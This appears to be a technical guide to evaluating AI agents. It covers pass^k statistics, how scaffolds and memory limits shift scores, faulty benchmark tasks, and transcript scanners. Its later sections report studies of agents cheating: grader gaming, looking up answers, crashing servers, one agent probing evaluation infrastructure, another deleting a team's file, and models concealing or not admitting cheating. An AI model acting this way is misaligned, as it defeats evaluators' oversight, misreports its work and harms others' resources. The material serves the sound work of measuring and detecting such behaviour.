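The capture-the-flag scorer checks text, not the state of the container. This is enough because the flag is hard to obtain without completing the challenge. But in the refund test, an agent can write "your refund is done" without issuing the refund. The grader therefore has to inspect the environment when an agent could easily give the right answer without doing the work.

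The number of answers allowed and the choice of judge affect what the scores in such examples mean. The capture-the-flag agent may submit three answers in one trial and is told when one is wrong, so a pass means that at least one of the three was right. An evaluator who wants to know how often the first answer is right has to allow only one. According to the tutorial, a scorer similar to SimpleQA's has the model under test grade its own replies unless the evaluator names another judge. Most evaluators should name one, because judges favour their own answers.

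The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks*, a page of the same documentation, lists limits on messages, tokens, time and cost. It also explains how to swap one solver for another with one command-line option. The dataset, container and scorer stay the same, as do any steps the evaluator has marked as setup. This makes it easy to compare two scaffolds with the same model, or two models in the same scaffold.

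Inspect can also apply a new scorer to the saved log of an old run, which saves money when only the grading rule has changed. This works for a grader that reads the transcript, but not for one that queries a database if Inspect has deleted the container holding it, as it does by default after the trial. An evaluator who may want to grade the outcome again needs to save a copy of the end state.

### The formulas for pass@k and pass^k

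Two metrics summarise repeated trials of the same task. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, comes from the evaluation of code generation, where a model can write many programs and tests can identify one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* trials succeed, because a customer service agent has to get a task right every time, and a shop can't process the same refund several times and choose the best result.

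If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. The evaluator doesn't know *p*, only that *c* of *n* trials succeeded. Substituting *c*/*n* for *p* gives a biased estimate. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so pass^2 is 0.25, and the evaluator runs two trials. The observed success rate is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its square averages 0.375 instead of 0.25.

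The unbiased method is to count groups of trials. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*, which is zero if *k* is larger than *n*. Of these groups, C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success, and the share with nothing but successes, are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

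pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

In any group of *k* trials, the probability that all succeed is *p*^*k*, so the share of groups in which every trial succeeds is also *p*^*k* on average. In the example with two trials, there is only one group of two, and both trials succeed a quarter of the time, which matches *p*^2.

If an agent passes 6 of 8 trials and *k* is 3, there are 56 possible groups of three trials. Twenty of them contain only successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 20/56, or 0.36. Only two trials failed, so no group contains only failures and the estimated pass@3 is 1. The agent could still fail three times in a row. If its true success rate is 0.75, this will happen in about one of every 64 sets of three trials, but eight trials are too few to show that.

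Both formulas apply to a single task, so the evaluator must compute the result for each task before averaging over all the tasks. Suppose an agent always passes one task and passes another half of the time. Pass^3 is 1 for the first task and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the second, and the average is 0.56. Averaging the two success rates first gives 0.75, and cubing that gives 0.42, which is too low. For pass@3, the same shortcut gives 0.98, which is higher than the correct figure of 0.94. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent whose 75 percent success rate leads to 42 percent over three trials. That is correct for one task, or for tasks that all have the same rate, but real datasets mix easy and hard tasks.

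GPT-4o passed about 61 percent of trials on τ-bench's shop tasks. Pass^8 is the chance of passing a task in all eight trials. It would be about 2 percent (0.61⁸) if every task had the same 61 percent chance, and 61 percent if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the others. Yao and colleagues measured slightly under 25 percent, so the agent was reliable on some tasks but erratic on many others, which the average pass rate alone could not show.

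*SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of programming tasks in many languages, reports pass@1 and pass@3 on 60 tasks per language. On Python, Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@1 of 36.1 percent and a pass@3 of 36.7 percent, so it solved almost the same tasks every time. On Go, its scores were 15 and 25 percent, so it solved many tasks only some of the time. GLM-4.7 ranked ahead of Opus 4.5 on Go by pass@1 (17.2 percent) but behind it by pass@3 (23.3 percent). The standard errors on the pass@1 scores are about 4 points, so neither model has a clear lead.

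An agent that fails every trial is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that an agent is good. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores how reproducible an agent's results are on the tasks without known faults. One agent with a pass rate of 32.1 percent scores 0.69, while another with a pass rate of 80.8 percent scores 0.65. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only repeated successes. For the refund agent, a pass^8 of 25 percent means that if eight customers bring the same randomly chosen problem from the dataset, the agent has a one-in-four chance of serving all eight correctly.

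## How scaffolds, hardware and faulty tasks move an agent's score (2025 and 2026)

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how an agent's pass rate changed when they kept the model the same but changed the scaffold, the computer's memory or the tasks. Others reran the same agent without changes. The pass rates often differed by more than the few points that separate neighbouring entries on a leaderboard. Public leaderboards usually list an agent's pass rate next to the name of its model, and readers tend to treat the rate as a property of that model.

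### Three scaffolds for the same two models

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, three open-source scaffolds for programming. They ran each with two models on 50 command-line tasks, with one trial per task and a 15-minute limit. The instructions were nearly identical, but the scaffolds differed in their tools, what they loaded into the model's context and how they retried failed steps.

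| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest gap in pass rates between scaffolds was 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 18. Fifty tasks are too few to tell whether the scaffold made no difference or a large one.

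OpenCode reports about 40 times as many tokens as Goose, which looks like a much clearer difference, but the scaffolds count tokens differently. Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, against about 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, and 750 tokens would barely hold the instructions, so Goose's counter probably leaves out much of the text that the other two count. Vats and Golev regard the ratio as robust because all three scaffolds report a total, though they list token accounting among the possible causes of the gap.

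Scaffolds with similar pass rates also solved different tasks. When the task was to write a new program, OpenHands-SDK passed 11 of 16 trials and the other two scaffolds passed 6 each. OpenHands-SDK was the only scaffold in which agents submitted plausible but wrong solutions, which they did in 14 of 100 trials, so its users would have to check results more carefully.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

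The scaffold made a far bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, runs models in two scaffolds. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard scaffold as carrying forward only the notes that the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

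| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the other models, the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and the standard ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The results list does not name the scaffold for each score, but Claude's 97.7 percent presumably comes from the adapter, because it is so far above Claude's standard score. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 when both use the adapter, but 11 points lower when neither does.

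OpenAI had found the reason in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8 percent. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

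The scaffold changes how much reasoning seems to help. In the Standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting, including no reasoning.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard settings as the way to keep comparisons between providers fair. ARC Prize also worries about scaffolds that contain their designers' solutions. In an earlier test with Duke University, also reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built scaffold scored 97.1 percent on a known game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. This concern applies less to the adapter, which manages memory and contains no strategy for any game.

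ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says that they measure different things. The Standard scaffold tests all models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter tests each model with the features its provider designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent is 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent from two months earlier, but the gain on the standard scores was 55 points.

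### Whether a ranking survives a new scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how well leaderboards would hold up under other tasks and other scaffolds. They analysed 30,859 trials from 22 benchmarks, most of them from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure, reliability, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. For models on one benchmark, with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, it is

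*V*ₘ / ( *V*ₘ + *V*ₘₜ/*t* + *V*ₘₛ/*s* + *V*ₑ/(*ts*) ).

*V*ₘ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. *V*ₘₜ measures how much particular models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, *V*ₘₛ measures the same for particular scaffolds, and *V*ₑ is the remaining variation. The formula has no term for a scaffold that raises every model's score equally, because it doesn't change the ranking.

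Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except *V*ₘₛ/*s*. If *V*ₘ and *V*ₘₛ are equal and the leaderboard uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks there are. With four scaffolds, the limit is 0.8.

On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, was between 0.935 and 0.994. For rankings of the models themselves, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped much more for ranking models on agent tasks in general, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

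Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the ranking of models under one scaffold would match their ranking under another on the same tasks. The estimates ran from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95 percent interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and many combinations of model and scaffold were missing.

These findings fit the small gaps in the coding study. Hardy and colleagues found an 84 percent probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model, even where no scaffold is better overall. Vats and Golev saw the same pattern in the tasks that required a new program. They also compared three mature scaffolds with almost the same instructions, so one would expect the average scores to be close.

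Large gaps seem to appear when one scaffold doesn't provide something the tasks require, such as memory on ARC-AGI-3 or time on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved OpenAI models from the codex scaffold to terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench, and accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the models could do the work in either scaffold but needed longer in terminus-2.

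Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of an agent's configuration on four scientific tasks that required running specialist models. The information they gave the agent about the right specialist model and how to use it affected the results more than the time limit or replacing the agent's language model with one about eleven times larger. Extra time helped mainly when the agent already had enough information, or a capable enough language model, to use it.

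### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

The computer on which a coding agent installs software and runs programs also affects its score. Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard and as many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors.

The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced memory limits. A container has two memory settings, the amount reserved for it and the limit at which the system shuts it down. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount for each task, and Anthropic had used that amount for both settings, so a momentary spike could end a trial. The leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

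In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent of trials under strict enforcement to 2.1 percent at three times the recommended amounts and 0.5 percent with no limit. The pass rate rose by 6 percentage points between strict enforcement and no limit.

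Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to the falling error rate, but fewer crashes cannot account for all of it. Up to three times the recommended amounts, the pass rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on track to solve the task. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the pass rate rose by almost 4, so even if every trial that no longer crashed had passed, more than 2 points of the rise would be unexplained.

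The rest came from agents using methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a large set of Python data libraries, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others code the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes little memory. Either limit is reasonable, but the resulting scores measure different abilities. A tight limit favors agents that use few resources, while a generous one also favors agents that make good use of heavy tools.

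Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved amount and the shutdown limit separately, and set them close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. The right multiple depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten trials each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, because those tasks need less memory.

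Anthropic also suspects that scores vary with the time of day, because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this. It advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points until they know the configurations matched.

### The same agent, run again

An agent's score also varies between runs when nothing in the setup changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Most papers run each task only once, but the same agent's pass rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points.

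An agent's runs are prone to diverge because each step becomes part of the input to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two trajectories on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and that these small differences grow into different strategies. An agent may settle on a different repair depending on which file it opens first.

A standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points on 500 tasks implies that many of the tasks pass in some runs and fail in others. If the tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of this size would result if 225 of them each passed half the time and the other 275 always gave the same result. The number of passes among the 225 would have a standard deviation of √(225 × 0.25), or 7.5 tasks, which is 1.5 percent of 500.

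Comparing two agents makes the problem worse, since both scores vary. With one run each, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so two equally good agents could easily finish 4 points apart. Averaging five runs of each reduces that to about 2 points. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that these may be noise. (More runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 500 tasks, if the claim is about programming in general.)

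Wiedmann and colleagues found even less consistency with smaller open models and time limits of 5 to 20 minutes. They ran every configuration five times on each task, and in 42 percent of cases the agent submitted an answer in some runs but not in others. They concluded that comparing configurations requires about five runs of each.

### Tasks and graders that are wrong

Repeating a trial does not correct for a faulty task, because the fault is present in every trial. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated checks and a judge model, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Defects can be in the instructions, the grader or the environment, and an environment can break after release when software it downloads changes.

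They published the repaired tasks as version 2.1 and compared the scores of 19 agents. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). The old ranking was therefore reliable enough for most choices between agents, but the old scores would have misled anyone checking whether an agent could do a certain share of the work or had passed a safety threshold.

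CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research using its code, had more serious problems. According to Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42 percent. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that randomness made the results of some tasks impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and a move to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95 percent. Because both the tasks and the scaffold changed, the two scores do not show how much each change contributed.

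Hardy and colleagues found high agreement between scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which is consistent with this jump. A strict grader or a restrictive scaffold can make every model's score too low by a similar amount, leaving their ranking unchanged.

Faulty tasks can also let bad work pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35.2 percent passed by the best agent in the original τ-bench study. In many of those tasks, the company's policy forbids what the customer wants, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

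Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records by itself. The grader checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report, and gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

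Zhang and colleagues made the models do this work and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for two older open models. Both changes were needed. In the old scaffold, all the models submitted identical records, so even a better grader gave them equal scores. The old grader, meanwhile, left most of the models' real mistakes unpenalized. Zhang and colleagues also audited τ-bench, whose grader checks the outcome, and found that switching between its four built-in scaffolds moved one model's average score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking.

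Evaluators can look for such faults cheaply, before they test any model, by running an agent that does nothing and a script that follows fixed rules. If either scores well, a high score from a model means little. (Capable agents also find and exploit weak graders on their own, which is a separate problem.)

### Terminal-Bench's version numbers

After a benchmark is repaired, old and new scores may no longer be comparable. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, including two that all the latest models solved in five out of five trials and two whose solutions had become public. They also reset the memory, processor and time limits using Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with ample resources and then find a lower setting that leaves the scores unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

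With this release, Terminal-Bench adopted a numbering scheme that lets users tell from the version number what to do with their old results. The examples in the table apply the scheme to the refund test.

| Number that goes up | What changed | Example from the refund test | Old results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (3.0 to 4.0) | something the agent encounters | a clearer instruction, a new tool, more memory | run the trials again |
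| Second (4.0 to 4.1) | only the grader | accepting "$60" as well as "$60.00" | grade the saved trials again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | neither | a correction to the documentation | keep the grades |

The scheme works because the environment, the grader and the documentation are separate parts. An agent chooses its steps in response to its instructions, tools and surroundings. If any of these change, it might act differently, and an old trajectory says little about what it would do now. A change to the grader comes after the agent has finished, so the work stays valid and only the verdict needs revising. CORE-Bench's rounding problem would have been a change of this second kind. Its ambiguous instructions would have required new trials. (Regrading a refund trial also requires a saved copy of its final database.)

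Terminal-Bench includes in the third category pinning a software package to one version, so that later updates cannot alter the environment. Grades from before such a change remain comparable if the earlier agents worked with that same version. If they worked with a different version, they faced a different environment, and the evaluator should rerun their trials.

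## Reading transcripts to find results that do not count (2025 and 2026)

Even a sound task in a well-configured environment can produce a result that should not count. A pass is invalid if the agent found the answer somewhere, or satisfied the grader, without doing the task. A failure is invalid if a tool broke or the model refused to try, because the trial is then poor evidence of what the agent can do. In the refund test, one agent might copy the right amount from a test file left in the environment, and another might fail because the payment service was down. A grader that checks only the final database would pass the first agent and fail the second.

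The evidence of both mistakes is in the transcript, so evaluators have to keep the full transcript, including tool results and error messages, and read it before they trust the score.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's transcripts contained

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did this on a large scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, science and customer service. The 21,730 trials cost about $40,000. They published all the transcripts, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They searched 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a program in which language models look for behaviour described in a rubric.

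Some passing results were invalid. On AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results into their code to pass the tests.

Many failures were doubtful too. In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. An agent can work around a broken browser and then fail for another reason, so these failures are not necessarily all invalid. Other failures came from the instructions. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it wasn't sure it had enough.

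The most expensive problem was in a scaffold from τ-bench's official code. Its prompt included worked examples taken from the benchmark's tasks, so agents using it had seen some of the answers. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the trials, and dropped the scaffold from their results.

### How often agents cheat

Evaluators usually use the word "cheating" for behaviour that produces an invalid pass. In December 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a review of its own past evaluations, which was possible because it had kept the transcripts. In the review, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. An agent can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule or meaning to deceive anyone. According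 to NIST's *Background* to the review, a result is invalid if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

Hamin and Edelman found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it produces something that scores well without fulfilling the purpose of the task. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, 0.3 percent of trials passed because of cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1 percent passed through solution contamination and 0.2 percent through grader gaming. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws, 4.8 percent of trials passed because the agent crashed the target server without exploiting the intended flaw. People confirmed each case but did not read every transcript, so these rates are lower bounds.

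Rates below 1 percent would hardly affect a leaderboard. Seven months later, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found far more cheating on Cybench in *Every Model Cheats*. They ran 22 models once on each of 23 challenges, with web search available and no instruction against cheating. Of 210 passes, 78 (37.1 percent) involved cheating. The pass rate was 41.5 percent, or 26.1 percent when counting only passes without any sign of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 challenges, but Claude had 8 passes without any sign of cheating and GPT-5.5 had 15.

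Part of the gap between 0.3 and 37.1 percent arises because CAISI divided by all trials, while Kouremetis and colleagues divided by passes. As a share of all trials, their figure is 78 out of 506, or 15.4 percent. They also counted any pass that contained a cheating attempt, even if the attempt didn't help, whereas CAISI counted only passes that resulted from cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating, but CAISI says its old Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up solutions, so this can't explain its low figure. Newer models and ready-made search tools are more likely reasons.

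*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI had tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat in some trials. AISI counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

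In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The agent kept trying to cheat and eventually attempted to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it shows that a faulty task can cause security problems as well as distort a score.

The startup Gray Swan measures cheating in its own right. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 safety benchmarks launched in December 2026, includes one on cheating. That benchmark covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8 percent. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another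 team was still using. The scenarios count equally, so an agent that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4 percent. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0 percent, could therefore come from as few as two scenarios, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for that.

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | trials that passed because of cheating | 0.1% to 4.8%, by benchmark and kind of cheating |
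| Kouremetis and colleagues | trials that passed and contained cheating | 15.4% across 22 models |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | trials with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% across 22 models |
| AISI | trials with any attempt to cheat | 14.1% for GPT-5.4 |
| Gray Swan | runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |

Only the first two rows estimate how many passes are in doubt, and those estimates apply only to the benchmarks, tools and instructions used. A low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios is a good sign for a model, but evaluators still need to check its passes on other tests.

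### Building a scanner

Evaluators can't read thousands of transcripts in full, so they use scanners, which are programs that search transcripts for a pattern using either a fixed rule or a language model with a rubric. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one. Its example scanner looks for invalid failures, to find out why models had scored unexpectedly low on capture-the-flag challenges.

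Dubois and colleagues first prepared the transcripts by removing empty and incomplete runs, putting the rest into one format, and attaching details such as the model, task and score. An evaluator should count the incomplete runs before removing them, because a crash may itself be an invalid failure. Dubois and colleagues then read some transcripts by hand, and they recommend including passes that took suspiciously few steps, failures close to a limit, and tasks whose results varied between trials. In their example, some agents had called a necessary step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

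They defined four categories to measure how often the agent refused. The agent could try in earnest, refuse at first but then make real progress, avoid the task without openly refusing, or refuse persistently and never try.

Their first scanner was a rule that searched the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed those that were worded differently. Rules work better for standard text, such as the error "command not found". The second scanner was a language model that read the whole transcript and chose one of the four categories. It also had to explain its verdict and cite the relevant messages, which helps people check the verdict and makes the model less likely to report things that are not there. At first the model sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so the prompt had to make its role clear.

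To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner had an F1 score (a measure explained below) of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused at all, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99.0 percent of the time. Some models gave up after declaring the challenge unsolvable, which the definitions did not cover. The researchers found this gap by reading the scanner's verdicts, added the behaviour to the definition of avoiding the task, and ran the scanner again.

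They used Inspect Scout, an open-source library that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. It runs both kinds of scanner on the transcripts that the Inspect framework saves and compares the results with human labels.

A scanner for cheating needs more context than one for refusals. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving three reviewer models the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and examples of what does and does not count. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a detection if the average is at least 5. Without the intended solution, the reviewers often mistook legitimate methods for cheating. CAISI also found it useful to start with a scanner that flagged too much, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases it misses.

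### Precision and recall in the refund test

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent five times on each of 200 tasks, and 800 of the 1,000 trials pass. It then learns that some test files in the environment revealed the right refund amounts. Staff run a scanner on the 800 passing transcripts, and it flags 50 in which the agent seems to have used those files. Staff read all 50 and confirm that the agent used the files in 30 of them.

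Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the behaviour, here 30/50, or 0.60. Recall is the same measure as a judge's sensitivity, here the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flagged. To estimate it, the staff also have to read transcripts that the scanner did not flag. They draw 150 of the other 750 at random and find two more cases, which suggests about 10 among all 750. The estimated recall is then 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two measures:

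F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 0.67 here.

By this estimate, 40 of the 800 passes are invalid, and only 76 percent of the trials are valid passes. The recall figure is very uncertain because finding two cases in a sample of 150 is compatible with 2 to about 33 cases among the 750, so recall could be between 48 and 94 percent. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent flagged, which tests precision but not recall.

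The staff then look at the mistakes. If most of the 20 false alarms are trials in which the agent listed the test files but never opened them, the staff can add such a case to the rubric as an example of what does not count. As with any judge, they should test the revised scanner on newly labelled transcripts, and test it again if they change the model that runs it.

A scanner's precision is lower when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90 percent of transcripts that contain cheating and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, it flags 90 of them and 9 clean ones, for a precision of 0.91. If only 3 of 1,000 do, as in CAISI's figure for Cybench, it flags about 3 cheating transcripts and 10 clean ones, and precision drops to about 0.2. A validation set with many examples of a rare behaviour is useful for estimating recall,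 but precision will be higher on that set than on the full collection.

Reading a random sample of transcripts does not replace using a scanner. If 0.3 percent of transcripts contain cheating, someone who reads 300 at random has a 41 percent chance of finding no cheating.

Evaluators can also create cases whose labels they already know. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on human readers or judges, but it detects only the shortcuts the designer planted.

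### Long transcripts and unstated reasoning

Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did well on short transcripts but missed cheating in transcripts with more than 100 messages, where the evidence might be a single command at step 200. They added a rule that searched every transcript for text that could indicate cheating. It flagged too much, because a command that is cheating in one place can be legitimate in another. The judge rechecked each passage that only the rule had flagged, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

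Some agents now produce far longer records. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed a trial in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent researched and wrote a machine learning paper. The agent launched 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work, and together they generated about 13 million tokens. Reading that much text would take about 650 hours, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

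Transect, which builds on Inspect Scout, shows a long trial on one timeline, labels what the agent was doing at each turn and links back to the transcript. For one set of labels, Claude Opus 4.7 classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five classifications agreed for about 82 percent of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues caution that such agreement does not make the labels correct, and they had no human labels to compare them with. Only two outputs received the label for forming hypotheses, which could mean that the agent rarely did so or that the scanner missed it.

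A transcript can also be incomplete. In the same trial, Transect found 922 records of one agent reading a file that another had written, but the purpose of 558 of those reads remained unclear. Pilditch and colleagues suggest logging more shell commands, messages between agents and file versions.

Scanners have to examine what the agent did, using its tool calls and their results, because neither its written reasoning nor its later answers reliably reveal cheating. AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), found an explicit rationale in the reasoning for 72 percent of cheating episodes, which leaves 28 percent with no such statement for a scanner to find. AISI did not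 have access to the full reasoning for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit to cheating attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time.

Even with a scanner, AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, which delays publication. Cheating can also be too common to correct for. AISI says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

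### What to do with an invalid result

Suppose the shop identifies all 40 invalid passes and also finds that 100 of its 200 failures happened while the payment service was down. The original pass rate was 80 percent. It falls to 76 percent if every invalid trial counts as a failure. It rises to 84 percent (760/900) if the shop counts the invalid passes as failures but excludes the 100 failures from the outage, and to 88 percent (760/860) if it excludes both groups.

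When a tool is broken, the obvious remedy is to repair it and repeat the trials. How to treat a refusal depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Refusals spoil a test of ability because they hide what the model can do, but a shop choosing an agent for its customers should count them as failures because the customer got no help.

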